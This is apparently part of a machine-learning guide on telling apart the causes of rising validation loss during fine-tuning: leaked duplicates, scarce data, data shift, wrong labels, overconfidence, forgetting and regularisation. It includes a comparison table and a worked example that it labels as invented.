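### Leaked and duplicated examples

If copies of training examples end up in the validation set, they hide overfitting. Suppose a fifth of the validation examples are copies, and all of the examples start with a loss of 0.50. As the model memorises its training set, the loss on the copies falls to 0.01 while the loss on the new examples rises to 0.60. The average is then

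$$0.8\times 0.60 + 0.2\times 0.01 = 0.482,$$

so validation loss appears to have improved slightly, although the model has become a fifth worse by this measure on new cases.

If validation loss on a small dataset keeps falling towards zero together with training loss, the two sets may contain some of the same examples. To check, a developer can search for identical and nearly identical examples across the two sets, remove them from the validation set and recompute the loss at the saved checkpoints, without retraining. Rewordings of the same question are harder to find than exact copies, but a good place to start is a group of validation examples with losses close to zero, far below the rest.

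### A quarter, a half and all of the examples

The most direct test of whether scarce data is the problem is to train on a quarter, a half and all of the examples, with the same number of steps, learning-rate schedule and validation set. Ideally, the half contains the quarter, and the developer repeats the smaller runs with different random subsets.

If the shortage of examples limits the model, the lowest validation loss should fall and come at a later step each time the data double. If the minimum is nearly the same with half the examples as with all of them, another doubling probably won't help much. The problem may instead be a shift in the data, wrong validation labels or a model that can't do the task.

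Matching the number of steps is important because the same number of epochs on a quarter of the data means a quarter of the steps. Mosbach and colleagues showed that having fewer steps can make it look as though small datasets cause unstable training. They reduced three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained BERT with 25 seeds. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, no runs failed on two of the datasets and only one failed on the third.

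Training on fewer examples still reduced performance on held-out data for all three datasets, even when the number of training steps was matched. The experiment therefore separated two effects that earlier work had not distinguished. Too few steps caused the failed runs, while too few examples caused the weaker held-out performance. On QNLI, the largest dataset, matching the steps meant more than 300 passes over the same 1,000 examples.

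O'Neill and colleagues varied the amount of customer data while fixing the number of epochs rather than the number of steps. In five of six combinations of model and task, two epochs on 15,000 examples gave the best result. At the same batch size, that takes three times as many steps as two epochs on 5,000. The minimum therefore came after more steps, as expected if scarce data is the cause.

The result of a data-size test depends on which loss the developer plots. More examples can improve a model's calibration as well as its accuracy, and recording the temperature-scaled loss and the task score for each subset helps separate the two effects. If only the ordinary loss improves, fitting a temperature on held-out examples might give the same improvement with much less effort.

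### From zero to extreme regularisation

A second sweep shows whether regularisation has any influence on the problem. It should run from no regularisation to a setting so strong that the model fits its training examples noticeably worse. Without that strong setting, a flat result is ambiguous, because the developer may have compared only settings too weak to have an effect. In a short run of full fine-tuning, a weight decay of 0.1 is practically the same as zero, so the sweep has to go far beyond the usual values or use a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights.

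For each setting, the developer records the validation loss and task score at that run's best checkpoint. If an intermediate setting clearly beats both extremes, regularisation helps and the original setting can be adjusted. If the results barely change until the regulariser is strong enough to raise training loss, and then get worse, no strength of this regulariser will solve the problem. If the best setting is zero, the regulariser was making results worse.

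Springer and colleagues found a similar limit in a theoretical model of fine-tuning. Regularisation delayed the point at which longer pretraining became harmful, but it also reduced performance on the new task.

### The causes compared

The table lists the usual pattern for each cause. Several causes can be present in the same run, so the other tests are still needed after one is positive.

| Cause | Training loss | Validation loss | Task score | Deciding test |
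|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to scarce data | Falls towards zero | Falls, then rises | May hold, stall or fall | With more examples at matched steps, the minimum is lower and comes later |
| Shift in the data | Falls | Rises or stays high | Poor on the validation source only | Loss on a third set from the training source keeps falling |
| Learning rate too high | Spikes or stays high | Spikes or ends above its minimum | Erratic | A lower rate gives a lower validation loss at the same training loss |
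| Wrong labels | Falls towards zero, slowly on the wrong labels | Rises early and steeply | Falls, or seems to | Correcting the labels removes much of the rise |
| Growing confidence alone | Falls towards zero | Rises | Holds | Temperature-scaled loss stays flat |
| Forgetting | Falls | May rise | Falls most on other tasks | Mixing in general text prevents the rise |
| Excessive regularisation | Stays high with dropout off | Stays high | Low | Both losses fall with less regularisation |
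| Leaked or duplicated examples | Falls towards zero | Misleadingly low | Higher in validation than in use | Validation loss goes up after the copies are removed |

### An invented run with dropout 0.3 and weight decay 0.1

The following invented run illustrates how the tests fit together. A company fine-tunes a language model with LoRA to sort customer messages into four categories. It has 800 training messages and 200 validation messages from a later month. The developer uses dropout of 0.3, weight decay of 0.1, a constant learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 16. The developer trains for 500 steps, or ten epochs, and computes all losses with dropout off.

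| Step | Training loss | Validation loss | Temperature-scaled loss | Validation accuracy | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.38 | 31% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 81% | 2.41 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 83% | 2.43 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 82.5% | 2.47 |

Training loss ends near zero, which rules out excessive regularisation. After step 100, validation loss rises by 0.50 nats but temperature-scaled loss rises by only 0.01, so nearly all of the rise comes from overconfidence. The differences in accuracy after step 100 are too small to interpret, because the standard error with 200 messages is almost three percentage points.

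The validation messages come from a later month, so the developer also tests 100 held-out messages from the training months. Their loss rises from 0.50 at step 100 to 0.95 at step 500, nearly as much as on the validation set, so a shift in the data between months explains little of the rise. The loss on individual batches shows no spikes. A second run at a quarter of the learning rate has a validation loss of 0.61 when its training loss reaches 0.10, compared with 0.62 in the first run, so the learning rate does not explain the rise either.

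Loss on general text has gone up slightly, which means the model forgot a little. When the developer mixes general text into the training data, that loss stays at 2.41, but validation loss at step 500 is still 1.04, so the forgetting had almost no effect on the task.

Two colleagues then relabel all 200 validation messages without seeing the model's answers and correct six labels. Accuracy at step 500 rises to 85%. With the corrected labels, validation loss is 0.51 at step 100 and 0.90 at step 500. It rises by 0.39 instead of 0.50, so wrong labels accounted for about a fifth of the original rise. A search finds no copies of training messages in the validation set.

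The developer keeps the corrected labels for all further tests and next trains on subsets of the data, again for 500 steps each.

| Training messages | Lowest validation loss | Step of the minimum | Lowest temperature-scaled loss | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.77 | 30 | 0.71 | 74% |
| 400 | 0.62 | 60 | 0.58 | 80% |
| 800 | 0.51 | 100 | 0.48 | 85.5% |

Every measure improves with more data, and validation loss reaches its minimum later. The first doubling of the data lowered the best validation loss by 0.15 and the second by 0.11. If that pattern continues, another 800 messages would lower it by roughly 0.08.

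Finally, the developer varies the dropout rate and weight decay. The lowest validation loss is 0.52 without dropout, 0.51 at a rate of 0.3, 0.53 at 0.6 and 0.70 at 0.8. At 0.8, the model no longer fits its training messages well. The original weight decay of 0.1 could shrink the adapter's weights by only about 1% over the run. Raising it to 10, which could shrink them by up to 63%, gives a lowest validation loss of 0.52.

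The model is overfitting a small dataset, and neither dropout nor weight decay can do much about it. Most of the rise in validation loss comes from overconfidence, a separate problem that is easy to correct. The developer keeps the checkpoint from step 200, applies temperature scaling, and uses the remaining time to label more messages.
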